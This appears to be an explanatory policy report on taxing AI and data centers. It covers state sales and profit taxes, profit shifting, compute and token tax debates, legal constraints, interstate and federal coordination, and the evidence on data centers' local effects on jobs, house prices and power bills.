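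A destination-based tax can still reduce investment in AI. If state B's tax raises prices, customers there buy less and the company needs fewer servers, but it has no more reason to remove servers from B than from any other state.

The last column of the table shows a problem for states that rely on profit taxes. According to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. Most state corporate taxes start from federal taxable income, so states are unlikely to collect much from them either. Even very profitable companies can owe little. Ramzanali cites effective federal tax rates of 2.4 percent for Microsoft and 1.4 percent for Amazon, against a standard rate of 21 percent. Some of this tax is only delayed, because a company that deducts the whole cost of its servers at once pays less now and more later, much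 as it would under a cash-flow tax.

A business customer with offices in several states can also shift its AI purchases to another state on paper, either by having an office there buy the services or by claiming that most of its staff use them there.

### Moving profit on paper

License fees between related companies can shift profit out of a state that taxes it. Suppose the AI company sells to B through a local subsidiary, which has $100 million of sales and $80 million of ordinary costs. The subsidiary also pays a $19 million license fee to a sister company that owns the model and is based in a low-tax state. If B taxes the subsidiary separately, the fee cuts the subsidiary's taxable profit from $20 million to $1 million and its tax from $1 million to $50,000.

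Many states prevent this by requiring related companies to report their profits together. The fee then cancels out, because one member of the group paid it to another, and B taxes its tenth of the group's $200 million profit. But most of these states let companies leave out foreign affiliates, so a fee paid to an Irish sister company can still reduce the tax. The states could require companies to include them. In *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994), the US Supreme Court let California calculate its share from a multinational group's worldwide profit.

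In Wossnig's simulation, a country like Britain buys its AI from a foreign developer, whose markup comes to about 13 percent of national output. Ordinary corporate tax collects almost none of this markup, because local businesses pay it as a license fee and deduct it from taxable profit. A 10 percent levy on AI revenue earned in the country collects 3.7 percent of output, whether the servers are there or abroad.

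That result follows largely from the simulation's assumptions, because the levy applies by definition to value recorded in the host country. The more useful test lets the developer record some of the revenue elsewhere. With several taxes on AI and robots in place, profit shifting reduces the host country's tax revenue from 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output, a loss of about 30 percent. The model takes the size of the markup as given, so these percentages illustrate the problem rather than forecast it.

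The levy also taxes much more than rent. To raise 3.7 percent of output at a 10 percent rate, it must apply to revenue worth 37 percent of output, nearly three times the developer's markup. The rest of that revenue covers costs and normal returns. When Wossnig lets the developer respond by supplying less AI, long-run output falls to about four-fifths of its untaxed level, though the size of the drop again depends on the assumptions.

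### Tax consumption and rent, spare the machines

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) offer a general rule for choosing among taxes on AI: governments should tax what people consume, tax rents wherever they can identify them, and avoid taxing what businesses use in production.

They spare business inputs because of a 1971 result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. A tax on an input pushes companies toward more expensive ways of making the same thing, which leaves less output to share. A government that wants to redistribute income does better to let companies produce as cheaply as they can and then tax what people buy.

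Korinek and Lockwood favor consumption taxes because these apply to spending whatever the source of the money, without discouraging saving. They show that a constant consumption tax at rate c has the same effect as a wage tax and a one-time tax on existing wealth, both at rate c/(1 + c). A 25 percent consumption tax is therefore equivalent to a 20 percent tax on each. If people also own land or another asset that nobody can reproduce, the tax takes 20 percent of the income from that asset too. The owner pays when she spends the income, and delaying the spending does not lower the rate.

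This argument is weaker for a state than for a country because the model assumes that owners of AI companies and users of AI pay tax to the same government. A shareholder who lives in California spends her gains there, and Maryland's sales tax applies only to what she buys in Maryland. A state that buys its AI from outside therefore collects consumption tax from the users but very little from the owners.

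Korinek and Lockwood apply their rule to two possible stages of AI development. In the first, AI replaces much human labor, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. A tax on compute (the hardware and processing that AI runs on) would discourage useful investment, so Korinek and Lockwood would consider one only if consumption taxes could not raise enough revenue. They accept a tax on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes and generates, if it applies to final consumers and exempts businesses.

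In the second stage, AI systems own most capital and use its output for purposes of their own, which a tax on human consumption cannot reach. Taxing capital, including compute, then becomes the main way for people to share in the output. In a simple version of the model, the best tax rate is

1 − β

where β is the value people place on consumption next year compared with the same consumption now. If β is 0.96, the government should take 4 percent of the AI systems' capital each year and leave the rest to grow. The model has only one government and the capital has nowhere else to go, so a state could not charge this rate alone and expect the same result.

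Korinek and Lockwood disclose in *Future tax policy* that Korinek has an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and say the company had no input into their analysis.

### The dispute over compute and token taxes

Some economists reject compute taxes more firmly. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, argues that the cost would spread to drug research, weather forecasting and fraud detection. The tax base is also small, so raising substantial revenue would require a very high rate, and the economic damage from a tax grows with the square of its rate. Data centers could also move to Canada or the Persian Gulf. If a single US state imposed the tax, they could avoid it by moving to another state.

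Albrecht also points out that a token tax that exempts businesses is a sales tax on consumer AI services. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* opposes taxing computing power but considers an ordinary destination-based tax on the final consumption of AI services more reasonable.

Supporters often want something other than revenue. The Nobel laureate Simon Johnson, whom Albrecht quotes, called a compute tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation." Someone with that goal wants the tax to reduce investment. But the more a tax discourages AI, the less it collects. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, Gordon and Patel want legislators to settle this conflict before they choose a tax. A state acting alone may achieve neither goal, because the same computing can be done across the border.

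Growiec and colleagues defend compute taxes for a different reason. They expect that once AI can do every essential task, computers and robots will be the scarce resource and nearly all income will go to their owners. Taxing this hardware and paying the revenue out equally to everyone would then reduce inequality permanently, while a token tax would reduce it only temporarily because AI software's share of income would shrink toward zero.

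Wossnig assumes almost the opposite, that the rent stays with the model. Neither has evidence from an economy like the one they describe. The disagreement matters to states because they can try to tax rent that stays with the model through sales to local users, but if the rent goes to the hardware, they have to tax machines that their owners can move. Growiec and colleagues concede that taxes on capital would often need international cooperation.

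Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, objects that economists' models leave out part of what taxes are for. Most countries tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits, though these models advise against it. He argues that these taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate, which may be worth more than the lost investment. A state's residents might also value that legitimacy, but this would not stop investment from leaving the state.

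Wossnig summarizes objections to a token tax from the writer Dave Friedman, who notes that developers design the software that divides text into tokens, so they could lower their tax by redesigning it to produce fewer tokens for the same work. A fixed charge also becomes a larger share of the price as prices fall. A tax of $1 per million tokens is 10 percent of a $10 price, but it doubles the cost if the price falls to $1. Taxing a percentage of what the customer pays avoids both problems.

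Other units can be just as arbitrary. Leahey (2026) criticizes a bill by Senator Mark Kelly that defines a unit of computation as 10 kilobytes of data. A 3-megabyte photograph would count as 300 units and several pages of text as only one, regardless of how much computing either requires.

### Who pays

Customers pay most of a sales tax on AI. They pay all of it if competition has already pushed the price down to cost, and even a developer earning large economic rents may not absorb much of one state's tax.

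Suppose a developer with no close competitor charges $20 a month throughout the country and loses the same number of subscribers with each $1 increase in price. A state with 2 percent of its customers adds a tax of $1.20 a month. The developer would maximize its profit by lowering the national price by about 1 cent, so the state's residents would pay nearly all of the tax. The developer would also lose the profit on subscribers who cancel, but the state would not collect that money. If every state charged the same tax, the developer would lower its price by 60 cents and so absorb half of the tax.

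When states coordinate their sales taxes on AI, part of the cost shifts from residents to the developer's owners, as it does with taxes on capital. But a state that adopts a sales tax on its own does not lose its data centers.

A corporate income tax apportioned by sales is more likely to fall on people outside B. If the developer keeps one national price, it cannot recover B's $1 million by charging B's residents more than other customers. The cost falls on shareholders and, to the extent that the national price rises, on customers everywhere. The sales tax raises six times as much for B, but mostly from B's own residents.

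Taxes on a company's gross revenue fall between these two. The seller owes the tax, but the amount does not depend on its profit. A 3 percent tax takes 15 percent of the profit of a company that makes 20 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, and 60 percent of the profit of one that makes 5 cents. A company that is losing money owes it too. Sellers can pass the tax on to customers. After Britain introduced a 2 percent tax on the revenue of large digital companies in 2020, Google added a 2 percent fee to its bills for advertisements shown there.

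Maryland barred companies from listing its digital advertising tax as a separate charge on customers' bills. A federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that the ban violated freedom of speech.

### Taxes already in force

Maryland introduced a 3 percent sales tax on data and information technology services in July 2025. It covers large cloud services such as Amazon Web Services, according to Government Technology's *What to Know About Maryland’s Tax on IT and Data Services*. Bloomberg Tax's *Maryland Slashes IT Services Sales Tax Revenue Expectations* (2026) reported that the tax raised about $35 million in its first two quarters and that the state cut its revenue forecast for fiscal 2026 from $500 million to $110 million. The forecast for fiscal 2027 fell from $609 million to $220 million.

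At 3 percent, $35 million implies taxable purchases of about $1.2 billion in half a year. The original forecast implied more than $8 billion. Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Initial returns on IT and data sales tax falling short of estimates* (2026) quotes a legislator who helps write the budget as saying "we don't know why exactly." A University of Maryland expert suggested to Technical.ly that some companies may not have known about the tax. Businesses that use a service in several states can also pay Maryland tax on only the share they use there, which is reasonable but hard to check. The forecast may have been wrong, so the shortfall does not prove that buyers avoided the tax.

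Many buyers who pay Maryland's tech tax are businesses, so the tax conflicts with Korinek and Lockwood's advice against taxing inputs. The state Senate narrowly rejected a repeal and declined to advance a bill that would have exempted business purchases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Maryland Tech Tax Survives Repeal Efforts at Bill Deadline* (2026). An exemption would have reduced the revenue further.

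Chicago taxes cloud software under an older tax on rented property, on the theory that someone who uses a provider's computer over the internet is renting it. AI services that customers use in the same way can also fall under the tax. The city raised the rate from 9 to 11 percent in 2025 and to 15 percent in 2026, so a Chicago business that pays $1,000 a month for online software now owes another $150 a month in tax. A business can reduce the bill by moving employees to a suburb, because the tax depends on where they use the software. Chicago therefore has less room than a state to raise the rate.

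Washington State charges large computing companies a surcharge on their income from services, in addition to its general tax on business revenue. The surcharge applies to corporate groups with more than $25 billion in worldwide revenue that work in fields such as cloud computing, software or online search. In 2026 the rate rose from 1.22 to 7.5 percent, and the annual cap per group rose from $9 million to $75 million.

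Washington bases the surcharge on revenue from customers in the state, so Microsoft and Amazon cannot avoid it by moving engineers out of the Seattle area. A group reaches the maximum once it has $1 billion of taxable revenue in the state. Above that level, the surcharge is a fixed annual amount, so the state collects no more from it as the group's sales grow.

### What US law allows

The US Constitution's Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade among the states, and courts have long held that the clause also limits state taxes. The Supreme Court judges those taxes by the four-part test it applied to Montana's coal tax.

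A state can make a seller collect sales tax only if the seller has a substantial connection with the state. Until 2018, this meant a physical presence, such as a store or employees. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that rule in *South Dakota v. Wayfair*. South Dakota's law applied to sellers with more than $100,000 of sales or at least 200 transactions in the state each year. A state can therefore require an AI company with many subscribers there to collect sales tax, even if the company has no office or server in the state.

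To judge whether a tax is fairly apportioned, courts ask what would happen if every state adopted it. Suppose a state taxed all AI revenue earned from servers in the state and all AI revenue from its residents. If every state did the same, a company with servers in State A and customers in State B would pay tax twice on the same sale, while a company with both in State A would pay once. The tax would fail unless the state gave credit for tax paid elsewhere. A formula that divides profit among states according to sales passes, because the shares add up to 100 percent. The Court upheld Iowa's sales-only formula in *Moorman Manufacturing v. Bair* (1978), although other states used different formulas.

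Public Law 86-272, a federal law from 1959, bars a state from taxing the income of a company whose only activity there is seeking orders for physical goods that it ships from elsewhere. A subscription to an AI model is not a physical good, so the law does not protect the developer, but it could protect a company that sells chips or robots. Qualifying is becoming harder because some states argue that a seller does more than seek orders when it uses its website to help customers or collect data. A New York trial court upheld a rule of this kind in 2025 but would not let the state apply it to earlier years.

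The Internet Tax Freedom Act, which Congress passed in 1998 and later made permanent, is the greater danger to new taxes on AI. It bans taxes on internet access and taxes that treat online commerce worse than similar offline commerce. Maryland's digital advertising tax charged companies between 2.5 and 10 percent of their revenue from online advertisements shown in the state, with higher rates for companies with more worldwide revenue. It did not apply to newspaper or billboard advertisements.

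The Maryland Tax Court ruled in August 2026 that the state's digital ad tax violated the act, according to WCBM's *Maryland Tax Court strikes down state’s digital ad sales tax* (2026). MediaPost's *Maryland Seeks To Reinstate Digital Ad Tax* (2026) reported that Maryland appealed in September. Despite its name, the Tax Court is an administrative agency, so its decision does not bind courts elsewhere. In 2019, an Illinois appeals court rejected a similar challenge to Chicago's tax on streaming services.

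A tax that applied only to AI could face the same objection as Maryland's. If a state taxed AI tutoring but not human tutoring, courts would have to decide whether the two are similar services. The state would be safer taxing both or extending its sales tax to software in general. Congress could also narrow the states' powers, and bills to override state AI laws might do so.

| Design | Legal position |
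|---|---|
| General sales tax that covers software and AI services, online or offline | Looks safe |
| Corporate income tax divided by sales | Looks safe for AI services; sellers of chips may have protection under Public Law 86-272 |
| Revenue surcharge on large computing companies | Less certain, especially if similar offline businesses do not pay it |
| Tax on AI services but not on similar human services | At risk under the Internet Tax Freedom Act |
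| Tax on online advertising only | Struck down in Maryland; the state has appealed |
| Tax on AI produced in the state and on AI used there, with no credit for other states' taxes | Likely to fail the test of fair apportionment |
| Lower tax rate for companies based in the state | Likely to fail as discrimination |

A state that chooses one of the riskier designs may have to refund the revenue. Maryland adopted its digital advertising tax in 2021 to help pay for school reform (Bramwell, 2026, *Maryland Fight for Digital Ad Tax is Not Over—Yet*). The Tax Court ordered refunds (CBS News, *Court strikes down Maryland's first-in-the-nation digital ad tax*), and WCBM's *Maryland’s $536M digital ad tax ruling* (2026) put the amount at stake at $536 million. A state that planned to send the revenue from such a tax directly to residents would have to hold it in reserve until the courts had ruled,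 because it could hardly ask residents to return the money.

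## Agreements between states and federal taxes shared with them

A state can tax AI sales to its own residents without help from other states, but those residents pay most of the tax. To collect more from data centers or shareholders, states would have to stop undercutting each other's taxes. They could agree to this among themselves, or Congress could intervene.

### Two states and ten data centers

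Suppose states A and B have equally good sites for ten data centers. Each state can charge $20 million or $12 million a year per data center, and neither will go lower. If both charge the same, each gets five data centers. Otherwise all ten go to the cheaper state.

| | B charges $20 million | B charges $12 million |
|---|---|---|
| A charges $20 million | A: $100 million; B: $100 million | A: $0; B: $120 million |
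| A charges $12 million | A: $120 million; B: $0 | A: $60 million; B: $60 million |

A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each collects more by charging $12 million, whatever the other does, so each ends up with $60 million. A common minimum tax of $20 million would give each of them $100 million.

States that compete year after year can sometimes keep an agreement that nobody enforces. A state that breaks it gains $20 million in the first year but loses $40 million in every later year if the other state cuts its tax too. The threat of that loss is weaker for data centers, because a state that undercuts once can sign 15-year tax guarantees with all ten companies before its rival responds.

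Now suppose each data center would earn $15 million a year more in A than in B. If B charges $12 million, A can charge up to $27 million, keep all ten, and collect up to $270 million. A uniform rate of $20 million would reduce that to $200 million, so A would refuse it. A would accept a minimum of $20 million, which would let it charge up to $35 million. B gets no data centers with or without the minimum, but the minimum would take away its best way of attracting some later. To get B's consent, A might have to share its revenue.

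### The Kansas–Missouri truce

The border between Kansas and Missouri runs through the Kansas City area, and for years each state paid companies to cross it. *Interjurisdictional Competition and Coordination* (Kim 2023) reports that from 2009 to 2019 Kansas spent $199 million to attract companies with 7,449 jobs, while Missouri spent $212 million on companies with 6,565. Together they paid $411 million to move a net 884 jobs, or about $465,000 per job.

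Many residents commute across the border, so each state benefits when a company stays anywhere in the area. Kim argues that neither state should have offered companies much for this reason, and that governors were probably also seeking political credit. Kansas governor Sam Brownback, who had cut taxes sharply, cited companies arriving from Missouri as a sign of success. Missouri passed a truce law in 2014, but Kansas did not match it. In 2016 Missouri rejected a Kansas offer that would have allowed incentives for companies investing at least $10 million in a new building. The states finally agreed in 2019, after most people judged Brownback's tax cuts a failure and Kansas elected Laura Kelly, who wanted to reverse his policies.

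The truce between Kansas and Missouri stopped state incentives for moving existing jobs across the border within the Kansas City area. Most local development officials thought it worked, according to KCUR's *Kansas City faces a new economic 'border war'* (2025), though local tax breaks continued. One Kansas county halved the property tax of a food company that was moving 51 employees from Missouri.

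The truce broke down over larger targets, Kansas City's professional football and baseball teams. In 2024 Kansas created incentives to attract them, and Missouri made a counteroffer. Missouri's truce law expired in August 2025, and Kansas City, Missouri, withdrew the next month, as KCUR's *Kansas City, Missouri, pulls out of ‘border war’ truce* (2025) reported. The football team has since agreed to move to Kansas.

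The insurance broker Lockton is also moving there. The Johnson County Post's *Chiefs, Lockton deals signal crumbling of ‘border war’ truce* puts Lockton's incentives at $150 million, while Tuohey's *The Border War Truce’s Predictable (and Predicted) Problem* puts them at $125 million. Lockton expects to bring about 1,500 existing jobs and add 500. Governor Kelly says the truce allows the deal because the company is expanding. Tuohey warned in 2019 that the truce's exception for new jobs would permit such deals.

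That exception would cover every new data center, since none has existing jobs to move. Two states also cannot stop a company from building in a third, so a truce on data centers would need many states to join. States have shown little interest in doing so. Kim reports that between 2019 and 2023, fifteen states introduced bills to join a compact against using subsidies to poach companies, and only one passed its bill.

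### The federal estate tax credit

Congress ended a similar tax competition in the 1920s without requiring the states to trust each other. Nearly every state then taxed estates or inheritances, but Florida's constitution prohibited an estate tax, which made the state attractive to rich people from elsewhere. *Interstate Competition and State Death Taxes* describes how states asked Congress for help between 1924 and 1926. Congress let estates subtract state death taxes from their federal estate tax, up to 25 percent of the federal bill at first and 80 percent from 1926.

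Suppose an estate owed $10 million in federal tax before the credit. If its state charged $8 million, the federal government collected only the other $2 million, so the heirs paid the same total as they would have in a state that charged nothing. Moving to Florida, which had no such tax, therefore saved them money only if their old state charged more than the credit. Florida gave up $8 million that it could have collected from the estate without raising the heirs' total tax.

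Florida challenged the credit in the Supreme Court and lost. The court in *Rouse v. United States*, a case about the 1924 version, reasoned that the federal rule was the same everywhere and that any inequality came from the states' own choices. Florida amended its constitution in 1930 and adopted a tax in 1931 to collect the amount of the credit, according to the Florida Circuit Court's decision in *Young v. Lewis* (1989).

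The credit worked for about 75 years, until Congress phased it out in the early 2000s. The Tax Foundation writes that this started a new era of competition among the states. Moretti and Wilson's evidence that billionaires left states with estate taxes comes from the years after the change.

Congress could use the same method for data centers. If it taxed each one $20 million and credited up to $16 million of state tax against that amount, a state would not attract data centers by charging less than $16 million. But a state could charge the full $16 million and return it to the company as a grant, at the federal government's expense. Congress would have to deny the credit for any tax that a state gives back.

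### Germany's local business tax

Each German municipality taxes business profits at a federal base rate of 3.5 percent times a multiplier it chooses. Federal law sets a minimum multiplier because some towns attract companies with very low taxes, and some of those companies move only on paper. A law published in July 2026 raised the minimum from 200 to 280 percent, which lifts the lowest possible tax from 7 to 9.8 percent of profit, according to Orbitax's *Germany Enacts Law to Increase Minimum Trade Tax and Other Changes*. The change affects few places, since a document from the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, cites a count of only 23 municipalities below 280 percent. A Bundesrat proposal would raise the minimum to 300 percent because the incentive to move to low-tax towns remains strong.

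German municipalities divide the taxable profit of a company that operates in several of them according to the wages it pays in each. Data centers have few employees, so the towns that host them receive little (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, *Gewerbesteuerliche Anreize für Gemeinden zur Ansiedlung von Rechenzentren*, 2024). A September 2026 government bill (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Einkommensteuerreformgesetzes 2027*, 2026) would divide only a tenth of data center operators' profit by wages and the other nine-tenths by each site's contracted electrical capacity.

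Suppose an operator makes a profit of €100 million. Its only data center is in a small town, where it pays 5 percent of its wages, and it pays the rest in a city. The town can now tax €5 million of the profit. Under the bill it could tax €90.5 million (10% × €5 million + 90% × €100 million).

The bill would also give the company more reason to look for a low-tax town. Moving the data center from a town with a multiplier of 450 percent to one with 280 percent saves about €0.3 million a year under the current rule but would save €5.4 million under the new one. Paying host towns more therefore strengthens competition among them, which makes the minimum multiplier more important.

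The new rule would apply only to businesses that only operate data centers. A cloud company with other activities would not be covered unless it put its data centers in a separate subsidiary. DStGB (2026), an association of German municipalities, considers the rule only one part of a fair share for host towns and wants the government to examine further payments, like those from wind and solar projects. In December, dpa-AFX's *Kommunen sollen an Steuern von Rechenzentren verdienen* (2026) still described sharing the revenue with host towns as a plan.

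### A federal tax shared with the states

If Congress taxed every American data center at the same rate, companies could not avoid the tax by choosing another state. The tax would not change the differences between sites, so a state with a location rent could still tax that rent.

Congress would have to decide how to share the revenue. If it distributed $5 billion, a state with 20 percent of the country's data centers and 3 percent of its population would get $1 billion if the money were divided by number of data centers, but $150 million if it were divided by population. Paying host states compensates them for noise and strain on the grid, but it also revives competition for data centers, which sharing by population avoids. A state that expects $10 million a year from each new data center can spend up to $10 million a year on subsidies to attract it.

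States could not count on shared federal revenue lasting. Congress created a general revenue-sharing program in 1972, dropped the states from it after 1980, and ended it in 1986.

### Senator Wyden's proposal

In August 2026, the Senate Finance Committee's Democratic staff, who work for its senior Democrat, Ron Wyden, proposed a federal tax on data center operators in *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026). Operators would pay a "low single-digit rate" on the gross revenue of their data centers in the United States. The tax would exempt small local operators that do not sell to hyperscalers, and most companies would owe less if some of their equipment dated from before 2024. New data centers would also lose some federal tax breaks, including the right to deduct the whole cost of equipment at once.

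A company that runs its own AI service in its own data center may record no revenue for the data center. For the largest operators and customers, the staff would calculate minimum revenue as the data center's costs plus a profit markup. If a year's share of building and equipment costs, plus electricity, wages and other expenses, came to $200 million, a 10 percent markup would make the minimum $220 million. At a tax rate of 3 percent, the company would owe at least $6.6 million.

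The proposal does not promise the states a share. The staff asked for comments on how to spend the money, and Wyden wants to give priority to people whom AI harms economically.

In *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) objects that a tax on revenue ignores whether a company can pay. Walczak's model data center has $220 million of revenue and a 15 percent margin, so a 3 percent tax would take 20 percent of its profit. In Santa Clara County, where Walczak estimates that existing taxes take 80 percent of profit, the tax would leave the owner no profit. With a 10 percent margin, taxes would exceed profit in four of the twelve places that Michel compares.

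These totals are high partly because Walczak's model assumes a low return on investment. Michel also holds revenue fixed, although a tax on every American data center would probably raise prices, so customers would bear part of it. But Michel is right that the tax would be heaviest on operators with the thinnest margins, which are the least likely to earn rent. Ending the immediate deduction for equipment would make this worse, because that deduction lets a cash-flow tax leave the normal return untaxed.

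Michel would rely on existing taxes on profits and capital gains. These taxes target economic rent better, but they raise little from AI developers that are still losing money and nothing from shareholders who never sell.

### Federal AI funds

Two other senators have proposed public funds paid for by AI or technology companies. Faivre and Cen describe Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would use a one-time, stock-based tax on large AI companies to start a public investment fund. Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would use contributions from technology companies to support workers, infrastructure and environmental projects.

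A fund that owned shares would gain when investors expected higher profits, even if the company had not yet made a profit. Shareholders could not avoid a tax on the company by moving from California to Texas. But states would benefit only if Congress distributed the money to their governments or paid it as dividends to their residents.

Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, whereas most other bills need more votes in the Senate. A later Congress could repeal the tax the same way.

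### Equalization in Canada

Canada uses federal money to narrow the gap between provinces with valuable industries and those without. The federal government estimates how much each province could raise per resident at average tax rates and pays provinces whose estimate is below a national standard. If the standard is $10,000 and a province could raise $8,000, it receives about $2,000 per resident.

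Alberta, which has most of Canada's oil, keeps its royalties and pays nothing into the federal equalization program from its provincial budget. Its residents and companies help fund the program through federal taxes, and the province has not received an equalization payment since the 1960s. Newfoundland and Labrador stopped qualifying in the late 2000s, after offshore oil made it richer, and qualified again in 2024. The formula counts at most half of a province's resource revenue, so a province that finds oil keeps part of the gain.

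Equalization also weakens tax competition. Suppose a province that receives payments attracts data centers that would bring in $100 million at average tax rates. Its payment falls by nearly $100 million. If it attracted them with lower rates and collected only $60 million, it would end up almost $40 million worse off. This discourages undercutting, but it also leaves poorer provinces with little financial reason to welcome data centers.

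The United States has no comparable program. If Congress created one, California could keep its tax on stock-based pay while federal taxpayers, including Californians, supported states with few AI companies.

### Federal limits on state AI taxes

Congress could also restrict what states may tax. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state laws that regulate AI models and systems. The ban covered taxes and fees, with an exception for general laws that treated comparable non-AI systems the same way. Fees also had to be reasonable and based on cost.

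Under the proposed ban, a state could have kept a sales tax on all software, including AI, but not a tax on chatbots alone. It could probably also have kept property taxes on servers, because the ban covered AI models and systems rather than the equipment they run on. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

In December 2025, President Trump ordered advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but leave alone state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. The order itself could not cancel a state tax. If Congress passed a law along these lines and reused the House's wording on taxes, taxes on AI services would be more vulnerable to being overridden than taxes on data centers.

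### Competition between countries

A federal tax would stop companies from pitting states against each other, but they could still build abroad. Wyden's staff have not decided how to treat foreign data centers that serve American customers. They suggest that the U.S. lead in advanced data centers and barriers other than taxes may keep companies from leaving.

They take a firmer position on data centers in space, which would owe the tax on services to American customers. If Congress applied the same rule to data centers in Canada or the Persian Gulf, a company could not avoid the tax on its American sales by moving its servers there. Moving would still let it avoid the tax on sales to foreign customers, unless Congress exempted those sales for data centers in the United States.

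Countries have also tried to limit this competition. In 2021 more than 130 agreed to a minimum tax of 15 percent on large multinationals' profits. As with the estate tax credit, a country gains less by taxing below that minimum, because another country can collect the difference. But in January 2026 negotiators exempted multinationals based in the United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, from the main rules.

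## Who receives the money

A data center affects local incomes and prices before any government spends the tax revenue from it. Some residents find work, houses may become more expensive, and electricity bills may rise or fall. The revenue then goes through a county or state budget, and the people who benefit are not always those the government intended to help.

### Jobs, wages and house prices

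Counties that attract data centers were already growing faster than others, so a simple comparison overstates how much growth the data centers caused. Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, in Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, compare places where companies built data centers with places where companies announced one and then canceled it. Their revised results cover about 1,500 facilities and 52 canceled projects, with job and wage records from 2003 to 2024.

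In the decade after a first large data center opens, local employment rises by 56 percent in data processing and 43 percent in telecommunications. These industries are small in most counties, so this adds roughly 100 to 200 jobs. Wages do not change, but house prices rise by 2 to 5 percent. The owner of a $400,000 house gains $8,000 to $20,000, and the next buyer pays that much more. The comparison with places where projects were cancelled is imperfect, because there are only 52 cases and local problems may have caused some of the cancellations.

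Only hyperscale data centers increase telecommunications jobs, since colocation tenants may have no staff nearby. Incentives equal about 2 percent of investment in counties with hyperscale data centers and 62 percent in counties with colocation data centers. An exemption from a 6 percent sales tax cannot equal 62 percent of the spending it covers, so the investment total for colocation counties probably leaves out most of the servers that tenants install. Even so, Bahar and Wright conclude that subsidies may matter most for the data centers that create the fewest jobs.

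*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) uses instrumental variables, which are factors that influence where data centers go but have no other effect on the local economy. When demand for computing grows worldwide, American counties close to long-distance fiber lines should get more data centers. The study predicts each county's data center growth from its distance to the nearest fiber hub and the growth of data center revenue in China, which does not depend on the prospects of any American county. A second predictor combines the county's 1980 share of the US urban college-educated population with data center growth in the rest of the world.

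The table gives the estimated effect by 2020 of a 2.7-fold increase in a county's cumulative data center revenue.

| Change from 1995 to 2020 | Comparing all counties | Comparing counties in the same state |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +3.9% | +2.6% (could be zero) |
| Number of tax returns | +5.9% | +4.2% |
| Total wages | +5.9% | +5.6% |
| Total income | +8.2% | +6.7% |
| House prices, as a share of the 1995 price | +17.7% | +13.6% |

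In the comparison of all counties, total wages grow at the same rate as the number of tax returns, so the average filer earns no more in wages than before. This agrees with Bahar and Wright's finding on wages and suggests that many of the gains go to people who move in. Total income, which includes profits and investment gains, grows faster than wages.

House prices roughly doubled in the average county over those 25 years, so 17.7 percent of the 1995 price is about 8 percent of the 2020 price. That is more than Bahar and Wright found, and it may be too high. When the study measures only whether a county ever had a data center, the estimated effect on house prices is 77 percent of the 1995 price, which is hard to believe for buildings with so few employees. Cities with many college graduates in 1980 have since become richer and more expensive for many other reasons, and estimates that use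 the second predictor may count some of that increase as an effect of data centers.

In another version of the paper, Alvarez and colleagues replace both predictors with one based on where the terrain made fiber cheap to lay and where a data center can connect to it. This predictor is more credible because it is not systematically related to how counties were doing before the data center boom. With it, they still find gains in jobs and income and a lasting rise in house prices, along with heavier use of public water supplies.

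### The dispute over household power bills

The first version of the study also finds that data centers raise electricity prices. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) finds instead that they lower prices. Two of its three authors work at EPRI, a research institute that power companies largely fund, but its argument is standard in the economics of electricity.

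Much of a power bill pays for plants and lines that cost the same however much electricity flows through them. Suppose a utility has $1 billion a year in such fixed costs, sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and spends 4 cents per kilowatt-hour on fuel. It has to charge 14 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover its costs. If data centers buy another 2 billion kilowatt-hours and the existing plants and lines can handle it, the price falls to 12.3 cents. If the utility has to spend another $200 million a year on new equipment, the price stays at 14 cents. If it has to spend $300 million, the price rises to 14.8 cents.

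Watten and colleagues compare states from 2015 to 2024 to find out which case is typical. They predict data center growth from the length of highway that a 1947 federal plan assigned to each state, because fiber lines tend to follow highways. They estimate that 10 percent more data center capacity lowered residential electricity prices by about 0.4 percent. This implies that capacity growth between 2019 and 2024 lowered the average household's rate by 6 percent, but the estimate falls to about 3 percent when they use data from only those years.

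Alvarez and colleagues instead measure the average price that all customers in a county paid, and their data stop in 2020. They appear to find an increase of 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about 8 percent of the 2020 price. The estimate looks like 0.9 percent, but their figures seem to be in dollars. Read as percentages, the figures would mean that the average county's price rose only 3.8 percent from 1995 to 2020, while the national average rose by about half, or 3.7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

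Both estimated effects are much smaller when the researchers don't compare one state with another. Among counties in the same state, Alvarez and colleagues find almost no effect on electricity prices. When Watten and colleagues compare each state with itself over time, without using the highway plan, the price reduction is less than a tenth of their main estimate. States differ in many ways that affect electricity prices. California's prices rose nearly 40 percent from 2021 to 2024, largely because of wildfire costs, though the state added few data centers. In Virginia, where data centers use more than a fifth of the power, prices rose by close to the average.

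Comparing counties within a state can also miss the effect of data centers on bills when one utility charges the same rates across many counties, because data centers in one county then change bills in all of them. The evidence up to 2024 is therefore consistent with a small effect in either direction.

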